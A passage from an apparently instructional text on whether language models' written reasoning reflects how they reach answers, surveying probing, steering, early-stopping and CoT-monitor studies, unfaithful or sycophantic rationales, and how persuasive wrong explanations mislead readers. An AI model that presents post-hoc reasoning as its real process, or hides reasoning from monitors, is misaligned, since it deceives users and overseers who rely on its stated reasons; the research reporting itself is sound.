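Editing a post can show which words the verdict depends on, but not when the model reached it. In the photo example, the model has processed the whole post by token 100, before it writes anything. If its hidden state there already points to "complaint", the next 50 tokens may be reasons for a conclusion it has already reached. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested for this in five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, two from the Gemma 2 family and three from Qwen 2.5.

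### Predicting the answer from the prompt

The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether a statement about the order of some objects followed from a description, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". Each task had 500 questions for training a probe and another 500 for testing it.

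The probe read the hidden state at the final colon, the last token before the reasoning. It is simpler than a logistic regression. The researchers averaged the training states that preceded a "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

*w* = mean state before "yes" − mean state before "no"  
score = cosine similarity of *h* and *w*

The probe's target was the answer the model later gave, whether or not it was correct. The two options appeared in random order, so the probe had to predict the meaning of the answer rather than the letter A or B.

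The results are AUCs, the measure used earlier for the dementia classifiers. If two "yes" questions score 0.30 and 0.10 and two "no" questions score 0.20 and −0.10, there are four ways to pair a "yes" question with a "no" question. The "yes" question scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. The accuracies in this table are averages over the five models.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
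|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Social judgements | 0.993 to 0.998 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Sports | 0.808 to 0.961 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logic | 0.688 to 0.878 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

The AUCs are slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best layer by its test score. Even so, on the first two tasks the probe could predict almost every answer before the model wrote any reasoning, and the reasoning barely changed the models' accuracy. On logic, the probe predicted answers much less well and reasoning improved accuracy, which suggests that the models worked out many of those answers as they wrote. The sports questions fit this pattern less well, because reasoning raised accuracy by about as much as on logic even though the answers were much easier to predict.

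### Removing the reasoning and replacing it

Cox and colleagues also took 50 correctly answered questions for each model and task, and replaced the reasoning with three dots. In 18 of the 20 model-task combinations, at most 20 per cent of the answers changed. They then had GPT-5 make small edits to the original reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. This changed many more answers, between 52 and 78 per cent on anachronisms and between 10 and 54 per cent on the other tasks.

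In the anachronism results, the models hardly needed their reasoning but often followed it when it was wrong. These findings are compatible because the two edits do different things. With the dots, the model has only the question, which is enough for most of these questions. Wrong reasoning adds text arguing for the other answer, and the model can attend to that text when it produces its answer. An answer can therefore be available before the reasoning and still change because of it. If an analysis misreads "Great" as sincere, the mistake could change a verdict that would have been right without any analysis.

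The dots show that a model can answer without the reasoning text, but not that it already had its answer at the colon. The model still processes the words "So the best answer is:" and can work on its answer while doing so. That may be why the dots changed at most 20 per cent of the logic answers, even though the probe predicted those answers poorly.

The largest Gemma model did the reverse on sports. The probe's AUC was 0.956, but the dots changed 52 per cent of the answers, about as many as guessing would. The state predicted the eventual answer, yet the model often didn't give that answer without writing its reasoning first. A good probe result is therefore not enough to conclude that the reasoning was unnecessary.

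### Steering towards the other answer

As with the sparse-autoencoder experiment on Gemma, finding out whether the model uses the probe's direction requires changing its internal state. Cox and colleagues did this by steering, which means adding a multiple of *w* to the state at every token after the prompt:

new *h*_t = *h*_t + *αw*

A positive *α* pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". They tried strengths of up to 20 in either direction, on questions the model had answered correctly, and always pushed towards the wrong answer.

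Any large enough push can damage a model's output, and a model reduced to guessing between two options would change half its answers. As a control, the researchers therefore pushed equally hard in a random direction at right angles to *w*. These random pushes changed some answers, but pushes along the probe's direction changed more for every model and task. The gap was widest for the two largest models, mainly because random pushes affected them less.

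The steered models' arguments often had one or both of two faults. The first was an invented premise that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The second was a conclusion that didn't follow from the premises. For example, one model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. In a random sample of 200 responses, GPT-5-mini classified 47 as having only the first fault, 40 as having only the second, and 108 as having both. When it classified the sample again, it gave 81.5 per cent of the responses the same label.

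The invented premises show that steering can change a model's written reasoning as well as its answer. The answer can also change when the reasoning still supports a different one, as in the unsupported conclusions. But the researchers also steered the tokens where the model gave its answer, so they may have influenced that choice directly. They acknowledge this and leave open whether steering changed a decision made before the reasoning. Separating these two explanations would require stopping the steering before the answer begins.

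It's also unclear whether the direction represents the answer itself. When Cox and colleagues converted it into next-token scores, the top tokens for anachronisms included "impossible". The state may therefore represent a general idea, such as implausibility, that determines the answer to this question. For the photo post, that idea might be something like dissatisfaction.

Even if the answer is settled early, the stated reason can be the true one. "Great" and "deleted" both occur in the post, so the model can detect the clash between them before it starts writing. If that clash leads it to "complaint", an analysis that cites sarcasm is correct about the cause, even though the model wrote it after the decision. A probe at token 100 can show that the verdict was predictable by then, but finding out why the model reached it still requires the edits to the post.

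### When the text catches up

The results were weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering changed hardly any more answers than random pushes did. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models work out more of the answer in the reasoning itself.

Much larger reasoning models can also settle on an answer early if the question is easy enough. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. At successive points in the reasoning, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

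- a probe that read the hidden states up to that point
- a forced answer, for which they cut the reasoning off and had the model choose at once
- a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text so far and could say that it showed no clear preference

On MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answer were often right from the start, well before the monitor could identify which option the model favoured. On GPQA, all three started with low accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's accuracy and the monitor's then rose at nearly the same rate, with slopes differing by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.417 on MMLU. For GPT-OSS, the contrast between the benchmarks was smaller, with average slope differences of 0.227 on GPQA and 0.435 on MMLU.

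In one MMLU example, the question was what "New World Order" meant. At the end of the prompt, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer a probability of over 90 per cent. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Another question was what a line of Python 3 would print. The model first favoured the answer correct for Python 2. At step 38 it considered how the versions differ, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

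Part of the gap on MMLU comes from the monitor's instructions. The monitor was told not to solve the question, to treat a review of the options as neutral, and to make no prediction if in doubt. When a text discusses every option before choosing one, its answer will therefore seem hidden, even if it is obvious from the question. Many generated analyses have the same structure, with the verdict at the end.

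The probe in this study learned how much weight to give each token so far, and averaged 88.0 per cent accuracy over all points in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU. A linear probe that used only the current token averaged 31.9 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. This linear probe had to work at any token in a long text, while the probe for the smaller models was always applied to the same colon at the end of the prompt, so the two sets of results don't conflict. If the company's analyses stop at arbitrary points, their last states may be equally hard to use.

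Reconsiderations, sudden insights and corrections were less than half as common when the model's answer seemed settled from the start. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90 per cent throughout. Those responses contained 0.020 of these moments per step, and the others contained 0.045. But they didn't reliably coincide with a change in the probe's prediction. A "wait" in the text is therefore some evidence that the model was uncertain about the question, but much weaker evidence that its answer changed at that sentence.

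Whether a question is easy also depends on the model. For the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, answers to the MMLU questions were predictable early in the reasoning. For a version with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half.

If the answer is predictable early, the rest of the reasoning may not be worth generating. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a web summary by the same researchers, reports that stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95 per cent confident saved 67.7 per cent of the tokens on MMLU and kept 96.7 per cent of the original accuracy. On GPQA, stopping early saved 33.4 per cent of the tokens with no loss of accuracy.

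### Predicting success without having the answer

A model's state can also predict whether it will answer a question correctly before it has worked out the answer. *Knowing Before Saying* trained probes for this on mathematics problems, half of which the model solved with reasoning. Before Llama 3.1 8B had written anything, a probe on its state predicted success on Olympiad problems with 76.4 per cent accuracy. BERT, given only the problem text, reached 69.1 per cent, so much of the probe's accuracy could come from the problem's wording.

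Yet Llama solved only 17.7 per cent of these problems without reasoning. When the researchers interrupted it halfway through and asked for its answer, it gave the same one as in the full run on only 28 of 100 problems. These states may therefore contain information about whether a problem is solvable long before the model has solved it. The probes of Cox and colleagues are better evidence that an answer is settled early, because they predicted the answer itself.

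### Where the written steps do the work

Written reasoning makes the most difference where each step needs the result of the last. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning on 25 tasks. These are some of their accuracies, with the direct answer first:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
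|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 0% → 66% | 2% → 89% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 9% → 85% | 20% → 90% |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 16% → 45% | 13% → 74% |
| Picking the sarcastic sentence (SNARKS) | 62% → 71% | 74% → 76% |
| Recommending a film | 63% → 53% | 66% → 60% |

In the arithmetic tasks, the model evidently computes the answer as it writes. Written reasoning helps much less with sarcasm, the task closest to the company's problem, and film recommendations got worse with it. Which tasks need written reasoning may also change, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found in November that models whose pretraining had made them better at predicting text were also better at reasoning without writing it down.

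Even when written reasoning ends in a wrong answer, the hidden states along the way may contain information useful for reaching the right one. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested this on the school maths problems by patching. They replaced the last state of a prompt that asked for a direct answer with the state at one token of the reasoning, then let the model continue. For Llama, at least one such patch led to the correct answer on 99.5 per cent of the problems. The original reasoning had also failed on the six remaining problems.

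That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers tried every token of the reasoning at 16 layers, or nearly 3,000 attempts for a solution of typical length, and needed the correct answer to tell which attempts had worked. After some patches, the model wrote out a new solution, so the patch may have started a calculation rather than supplied its result. When the researchers replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same length, 20.7 per cent still led to the correct answer. The content of the states therefore mattered, but in some cases disturbing the model with a random vector was enough.

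In their follow-up, Mehrafarin and Konstas combined the successful and unsuccessful states for each question into a single direction. Turning the last state of the direct prompt towards this direction raised Llama's average accuracy over the 25 tasks from 46 to 85 per cent, compared with 69 per cent with reasoning. But building each direction required the correct answer to its question, and when they averaged the directions for a task, accuracy fell back to 46 per cent. The method can't yet answer new questions, and a classifier trained on such vectors would have label leakage.

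The more useful result for the company is that, in the maths experiment with Llama, patches using states from the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded more often (33.6 per cent) than those using states from the last quarter (22.0 per cent). Final-token pooling would miss anything useful that appears in the middle of an analysis but doesn't last until the end.

### Comparing the states before and after the analysis

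If the state at the end of the prompt already predicts the human labels, the analysis may add little to the company's classifier. To find out, the company can train three logistic regressions on the same posts and labels:

before: *h*₁₀₀  
after: *h*₁₅₀  
both: [*h*₁₀₀ ; *h*₁₅₀]

The company should use the validation set to choose the layer and the penalty for each regression. The third regression has 8,193 values to fit instead of 4,097, so it overfits more easily. If it does worse than the other two, overfitting may be the reason, and the company could reduce each state to a few principal components before joining the states.

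If the company prompts the model only for remarks on the post, the state at token 100 is unlikely to contain the label. This puts the first classifier at an unfair disadvantage and makes the analysis seem more useful than it is. The company should also test the state after a direct question, such as "Is this post a complaint or praise?", followed by "Answer:".

Suppose the before-classifier gets 83 per cent of 1,000 test posts right and the after-classifier 84. If the after-classifier is the only one that is right on 35 posts and the before-classifier on 25, an approximate 95 per cent margin for the gain is

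1.96 × √(35 + 25) / 1,000 ≈ 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points. The true gain could be anywhere from −0.5 to 2.5 points. The company could rule out a gain of five points but not one of two, and "no difference" in the table below has to be read with that in mind.

| Result on the test posts | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No difference between the three | The final state adds nothing useful for these labels | Drop the analysis, or try mean pooling first |
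| After beats before, and both together add nothing more | Generating the analysis added useful information or made it easier to read | Check whether the verdict alone gives the same gain |
| Before beats after, and both together add nothing more | The last state has lost information about the post | Use the earlier state |
| Both together beat either one | Each state has something that the other lacks | Keep both if the gain is worth the cost |

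*Knowing Before Saying* contains the closest published comparison, although its probes predicted success rather than a property of the text. From the start to the end of the reasoning, probe accuracy for Llama barely changed on two of the three sets of problems (76.4 to 75.9 per cent, and 69.1 to 70.9) and rose from 60.0 to 69.4 on the third. The largest gain, from 64.7 to 80.2 per cent, was for Mistral 7B on the third set. BERT's accuracy on that set also rose, from 60.1 to 71.8 per cent, as it received more of the text. Mistral's failed attempts often included remarks that the question or its options might be wrong, and a classifier can use those remarks without following the mathematics. An advantage for the after-state may have an equally simple source, so the company would still need to swap the analyses and test the verdict separately.

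The company can also train the before-classifier to predict the model's verdict instead of the human label, as Cox and colleagues did. If the classifier predicts the verdict very well but predicts the human labels poorly, the verdict was predictable before the analysis, and the model's criteria for a complaint differ from the annotators'. More reasoning of the same kind is then unlikely to help, but labelled examples may help.

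An average over all posts can obscure a gain on the difficult ones. The company could measure the gain separately on posts to which the before-classifier gives a probability between, say, 0.3 and 0.7. If the analyses help only on those posts, it can skip them for the rest, much as Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning once their probe was confident. If one post in five needs an analysis, the average length in the earlier example falls from 300 tokens per post to 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 140.

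## Generated reasoning as evidence about a text or its author

The model's analysis also contains statements about the post and its author, whether the model settles its verdict before or during the writing. For example, it may include the statements that the author is fed up and that an update has deleted the author's photos before. The factual claim is that such statements are true, and a support worker who reads them will want to know whether to believe them.

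### Three kinds of statement

An analysis usually mixes statements that need different support.

| Statement about the photo post | Kind | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The post contains the word "again" | Checkable against the text | A search of the post |
| "Great" is sarcastic | Interpretation | Agreement among readers who know the context, or the author's other posts |
| The author is fed up | Inference about a person | The author's own account, or what the author did next |

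Some statements don't belong in the first row, although they seem to. For example, the analysis infers from "again" that photos had been lost before, but a search of the post can confirm only that the word appears.

Agreement among readers is also limited as evidence. If nine out of ten readers hear sarcasm in "Great", that is good evidence of how the post comes across but weaker evidence of what the author meant. All ten lack the same background information, so the nine might be misreading a tester who meant it cheerfully.

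A true statement of the first kind can make the others look better supported than they are. According to the analysis, "Great" is sarcastic because nobody is pleased to lose photos. A reader can check that the post contains the word and mentions the lost photos, but the sarcastic reading also depends on the generalisation about people, which this check doesn't confirm and which is false of the tester.

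### Flawed rationales with correct labels

Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models*, collected evidence on whether a correct label is a good reason to trust the analysis that accompanies it. They asked models whether a given language has a given feature, such as consonants made with both lips. The prompt listed what is known about related languages, nearby languages and the language's other features. Llama 3.1 70B answered yes or no and gave a rationale of at most two sentences. Five annotators then checked 180 of these rationales against the evidence in the prompt, so they were mostly checking statements of the first kind, which are the easiest to verify.

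On average, the annotators found a contradiction in 20.9 per cent of the rationales, though they agreed only moderately on which ones. A majority of annotators flagged 30 of the 180 rationales. Llama's answer was correct in 26 of those 30 cases, and in 29 of a random sample of 30 cases that no annotator had flagged. Errors may therefore be more common when the rationale is flawed, but the difference here is three cases.

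A correct answer was also easy to get, because the true answer was "no" in nearly all of the 30 flagged cases. Always answering "no" would have beaten Llama. For the language Anuta, Llama correctly answered "no" and cited the closest related language, but did not mention that, on the map, the nearest language with the feature was closer to Anuta than the nearest one without it.

Llama gave the same stock rationale, "Insufficient direct evidence", in eight of the 30 flagged cases, including all four that it answered incorrectly. In the other 22, it gave more specific reasons that a majority of annotators found faulty, but all its answers were correct. The stock phrase was therefore a better sign of a wrong answer than a faulty reason was, but not a reliable one, since it also came with four correct answers in the unflagged sample.

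Annotators can also miss errors in generated reasoning. Llama wrongly answered that the language Garo has implosives, a type of consonant, and wrote that the closest languages with implosives were nearer than the closest without them. On the map, the nearest language with implosives was 473 kilometres away, and the nearest without them was 121 kilometres away. None of the five annotators flagged this rationale, although they could see the distances.

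### Explanations that match wrong labels

A company can easily automate a check that each explanation agrees with its label. *SMARTER* used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each explanation from its toxicity classifiers logically supported the predicted label. One of the researchers independently labelled 150 cases and almost always agreed with the model's judgements. Between 96.4 and 99.6 per cent of the explanations supported their labels, depending on the classifier and dataset, and nearly all of those also fitted the dataset's definition of the label.

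The labels were much less reliable, with macro F1 scores of roughly 0.6 to 0.7. If a classifier labels 65 of 100 posts correctly and 97 of its explanations match their labels, at most three of the 35 wrong labels can have a mismatched explanation, so at least 32 have an explanation that supports them. Checking whether explanations match their labels is still useful for catching outputs that contradict themselves, like the Llama explanation of hate speech that ended in "Normal", but it can't catch a wrong label whose explanation agrees with it.

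The researchers also deliberately gave their models posts with incorrect labels, had them explain why the labels applied, and used the explanations in training as examples of what to avoid. They attribute the models' compliance to a "sycophantic tendency". The models didn't always comply, even when the label was correct. When the researchers asked two models to explain the correct labels of 384 posts, at least one model switched to a different label for 42 of them.

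### Arguments for either label

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLMs Hallucination Usable?*, used Llama 3 to generate arguments for and against every item in three collections of news and rumours. One true item reported that the White House was lit in rainbow colours after the US Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage. The argument for it was that the gesture promotes equality and respect, and the argument against it was that the report might be politically motivated and lacked credible sources. For a false report that Donald Trump had been disqualified from the presidential race, one argument was that no agency had announced it, and the other was that his exit was a strategic move to avoid losing a primary.

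The procedure also selected for persuasive arguments. Llama rated each item's credibility from 0 to 100, wrote an argument, and rated the item again. If the rating hadn't moved in the requested direction, Llama revised the argument, up to a fixed number of attempts. Because the prompts contained the true label, Zhang, Feng and their colleagues tested a separate classifier that received only the news.

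An argument is evidence for a label only if it is more likely to turn up when the label is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = P(argument | complaint) / P(argument | praise)  
odds of a complaint afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose that half of the company's posts are complaints, so the odds before are 1. These invented figures show how much different kinds of evidence would change them:

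| Evidence | Found with complaints | Found with praise | Ratio | Probability of a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, told to argue for "complaint", writes a convincing case | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| The model, asked an open question, answers "complaint" | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| The author has filed a support ticket about lost photos | 30% | 1% | 30 | 97% |

In the first row, the argument can be made for nearly every post, so reading it should hardly change anyone's mind. If it could be made for exactly the same share of both groups of posts, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 50 per cent.

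The company normally asks an open question, so the second row applies and the model's choice of side is informative. The verdict already contains that information, so the argument adds to it only if its content differs between correct and mistaken verdicts. Suppose the model mentions sarcasm in 60 per cent of its correct "complaint" verdicts and 50 per cent of its mistaken ones. The likelihood ratio for a mention of sarcasm is then 1.2, which raises the probability that the verdict is correct from 80 to 83 per cent.

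Arguments for false labels may also be worse than arguments for true ones. In the earlier finding, explanations written to fit a wrong label became redundant and chaotic. A reader who compares the arguments for both labels might spot the weaker one. Revising each argument until it is persuasive, as the fake-news system did, would tend to remove this clue.

### Explanations of cognitive decline

Medical explanations often combine all three kinds of statement. In *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to classify a recorded speaker as healthy, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease, and to explain the result. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the training explanations. As in the dementia study described earlier, they included the speaker's label in the prompt, and they asked Gemini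 why the person was classified that way.

Five neurologists rated explanations for 327 test recordings from 1 to 5, with one neurologist per recording. Gemini's explanations averaged 4.56 for clinical relevance and 4.70 for whether the recording supported the observations. Those by Kimi-Audio, the better of the two trained models, averaged 4.36 and 4.71. The neurologists could also correct Gemini's text, but they changed little.

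The neurologists gave these high scores to the evidence for each stated category. Cui and colleagues told them not to judge the category itself, and didn't show them the true label. On one of the two Chinese datasets, when Gemini had six labelled examples but not the answer, it classified only 39.2 per cent of recordings correctly, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing among three categories. Gemini could evidently write well-rated support for diagnoses that it often couldn't have reached on its own.

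Most of the rated recordings came from the other Chinese dataset, PUTH-AD, on which Kimi-Audio's accuracy was 54 to 63 per cent, depending on the speaking task. Many of the explanations must therefore have supported a wrong category. The dataset's correct categories are also less certain than their names suggest, because they come from cut-off scores on two short cognitive tests, not from a neurologist's diagnosis.

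Cui and colleagues publish two of the failures. In one, a healthy retired person described reading, playing the stock market and walking in the park, and finished with "that's it". The model labelled the person mildly impaired, and its explanation cited "that's it", "old couple" and other informal phrases as possible signs of reduced fluency. The quotations were accurate, but healthy people use such phrases too. In the other, a person in the Alzheimer's group described a picture of a boy on a stool and a woman washing dishes as a grandmother handing something to a son and a mother cooking. In its explanation, the model counted these mistakes as rich content and concluded that the speaker was healthy.

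Editing a recording can also make an explanation misleading. Long pauses are a recognised sign of cognitive decline, but the organisers of NCMMSC-AD, the dataset on which Gemini did so poorly, had removed the pauses from its recordings. Any fluency noted in an explanation may therefore be a result of the editing. Cui and colleagues told Gemini in the prompt that the pauses had been removed, but a doctor reading the explanation might not know.

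Noise reduction can have a similar effect. In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested Kimi-Audio, without extra training, on 552 recordings, both in their original form and with the background noise reduced. The table shows its F1 scores for recognising each group.

| Version and input | Alzheimer's | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, sound only | 0.67 | 0.66 |
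| Noise reduced, sound only | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Original, sound and transcript | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Noise reduced, sound and transcript | 0.72 | 0.23 |

Noise reduction shifted Kimi-Audio's predictions strongly towards Alzheimer's, even though the speakers and their words stayed the same. Adding the transcript made the shift larger. Sun and colleagues didn't ask the model for explanations. If they had, it would probably have cited hesitations or vague words, which occur in most people's speech, and a reader would have had no reason to suspect the noise filter.

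They also found that classifiers trained on cleaned and selected recordings often scored higher on similar recordings, but those trained on the original recordings usually did better on an independent set of 56 people. A high score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that the classifier, or an explanation based on it, has picked up symptoms of the disease.

### Reasoning about depression, step by step

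In *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection* (2025), Shao, Wang and colleagues checked more of the reasoning than the neurologists did. They split the judgement of whether a tweet's author is depressed into eleven questions. The first is whether the author is describing their own state. The next nine cover the symptoms in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, and the last is whether the author is depressed. Three psychology professionals and three trained graduate students answered the first ten for 3,132 tweets. Labels for the last question came with the dataset, and the researchers kept only tweets whose original annotators had been very confident.

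Five open models then answered all eleven questions and gave reasons. The table compares their F1 scores on the final question with the share of tweets for which all eleven answers matched the human ones.

| Model | Depression label (F1) | All eleven answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 87.2 | 25.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.5 | 35.3% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 84.1 | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.6 | 39.5% |
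| Phi 3.5 mini | 78.4 | 17.8% |

The model with the best labels had the second-lowest share of fully correct answers. Formatting explains part of this, since Mistral followed the required format for only about two thirds of the tweets. The standard is also strict, because a model that got each question right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all eleven right for only 31 per cent of tweets. But a reader who accepts an analysis because its label is right accepts all of its statements, and these models usually got at least one statement wrong or left it out.

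The errors followed a pattern much like the "deleted" rule in the photo example. The models were more likely to label a healthy author depressed when a tweet contained a word such as "depressed" or "depression", and more likely to miss a depressed author when it contained no such word. About 22 per cent of the tweets labelled as not depressed contained these words, for instance in remarks about someone else, and 27 per cent of those labelled as depressed did not.

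Training on fully correct responses improved the model's step-by-step answers overall, but not its recognition of people who express depression indirectly. On the 1,082 tweets for which no model had answered all eleven questions correctly, the best version of Llama did so 23.7 per cent of the time. But among the tweets in this group without a depression word, the share of depressed authors it missed rose from 33 to 52 per cent.

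The human labels are also limited, because the PHQ-9 is a questionnaire that people fill in about themselves and Shao and colleagues had only the tweets. The annotators could record which symptoms a tweet expresses but not which ones its author has. Agreement with their labels supports an interpretation of the tweet, but a statement about the author's health would require asking the author, ideally in a clinical interview.

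### How explanations affect readers

Analyses that are persuasive but wrong could mislead the people who read them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with high-school graduates and difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every answer they judged correctly. Of the five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answers and the other four also saw some form of explanation.

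| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An explanation arguing that it was right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The second column of percentages can be calculated from the other two because half of the answers were wrong. One-sided explanations and full reasoning made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. People accepted clearly more right answers and fewer wrong ones only when they were given arguments for and against. Each figure in the first two columns is based on about 100 judgements, so the rise from 61 to 75 or 76 per cent is just large enough to distinguish from chance, but the fall from 53 to 47 per cent is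 not.

The two-sided version may help because it lets the reader compare both arguments. Palod and colleagues found that it helped most when people thought they couldn't solve the problem themselves. A support worker who has only the photo post is in a similar position.

Other studies also found that one-sided explanations increase trust in wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations raised agreement with correct and incorrect answers alike. When participants saw an explanation without sources, they answered correctly 78.2 per cent of the time if the model was right and 17.2 per cent if it was wrong. According to Palod and colleagues, the study also found that participants relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources or the explanation contained inconsistencies, both of which give the reader something to check.

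Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's reasoning. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. Adding written reasoning to a wrong AI suggestion made people significantly more likely to accept it, while highlighting the relevant words had no notable effect. The tutors were misled less often than the public when they saw only the AI's label. When they also saw its reasoning, without highlighting, the tutors were wrong 75 per cent of the time and the public 80 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

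Explanations can also reveal errors without a counterargument. The neurologists gave Kimi-Audio's explanations lower relevance scores when its classification was wrong, although they didn't know which classifications were wrong. Someone who reads that the phrase "that's it" is a sign of impairment can see how weak the evidence is, which they couldn't see from the label alone. The company could test whether its own staff notice such errors by giving them analyses that contain known ones. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) used a suitable design, varying the correctness of the reasoning separately from the confidence of its wording. The company could also have the model make the best case for each label, and ask staff to decide before they see its verdict.

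### Model labels as research data

Researchers often need a statement about a whole group of authors and not about one. Suppose the company wants to know whether desktop users are more sarcastic than phone users, and has a model label 1,000 posts from each. In truth, 20 per cent of the posts in both groups are sarcastic. The model recognises 80 per cent of the sarcastic posts. It also wrongly labels 10 per cent of sincere posts as sarcastic, or 40 per cent if they contain "deleted". That word occurs in 10 per cent of sincere phone posts and 40 per cent of sincere desktop posts. The model will then find this much sarcasm:

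phone: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 26.4%  
desktop: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 33.6%

The model labels about 82 per cent of posts correctly, yet it produces a difference of seven percentage points between the groups where none exists. With 1,000 posts per group, that difference is statistically significant (*z* ≈ 3.5). Labelling more posts would only make the false result look more certain.

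In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors change a conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several wordings of each prompt, producing 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the results with those from human labels. The conclusion was wrong for about 31 per cent of hypotheses with the most capable models they tested, and for half with the smallest. The models' labels more often hid a real difference than produced a false one. Even when the labels correctly showed a difference, its size was often wrong.

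The risk varied from 5 per cent for detecting humour to over 65 per cent for some ways of classifying ideology. It was highest, close to 70 per cent, for results near the threshold of statistical significance. A model's accuracy at labelling explained little of the variation, so newer models may reduce the problem less than their scores suggest. High agreement among human annotators did not protect against it either.

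By choosing among the models and prompts in the study, a dishonest researcher could have produced a significant result for 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses with no real effect, and reversed the direction of 68.3 per cent of the real effects. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers register their model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

Human labels gave the best protection against false discoveries. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. Statistical corrections for the model's errors brought false positives down to the intended level, but raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. Small human samples also miss real effects, and even with 1,000 human labels about a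 fifth of conclusions were wrong.

To compare phone and desktop users, the company would do better to have people label a random sample of several hundred posts from each group. These labelers should not see the model's analyses, which could bias their labels towards the model's mistakes.
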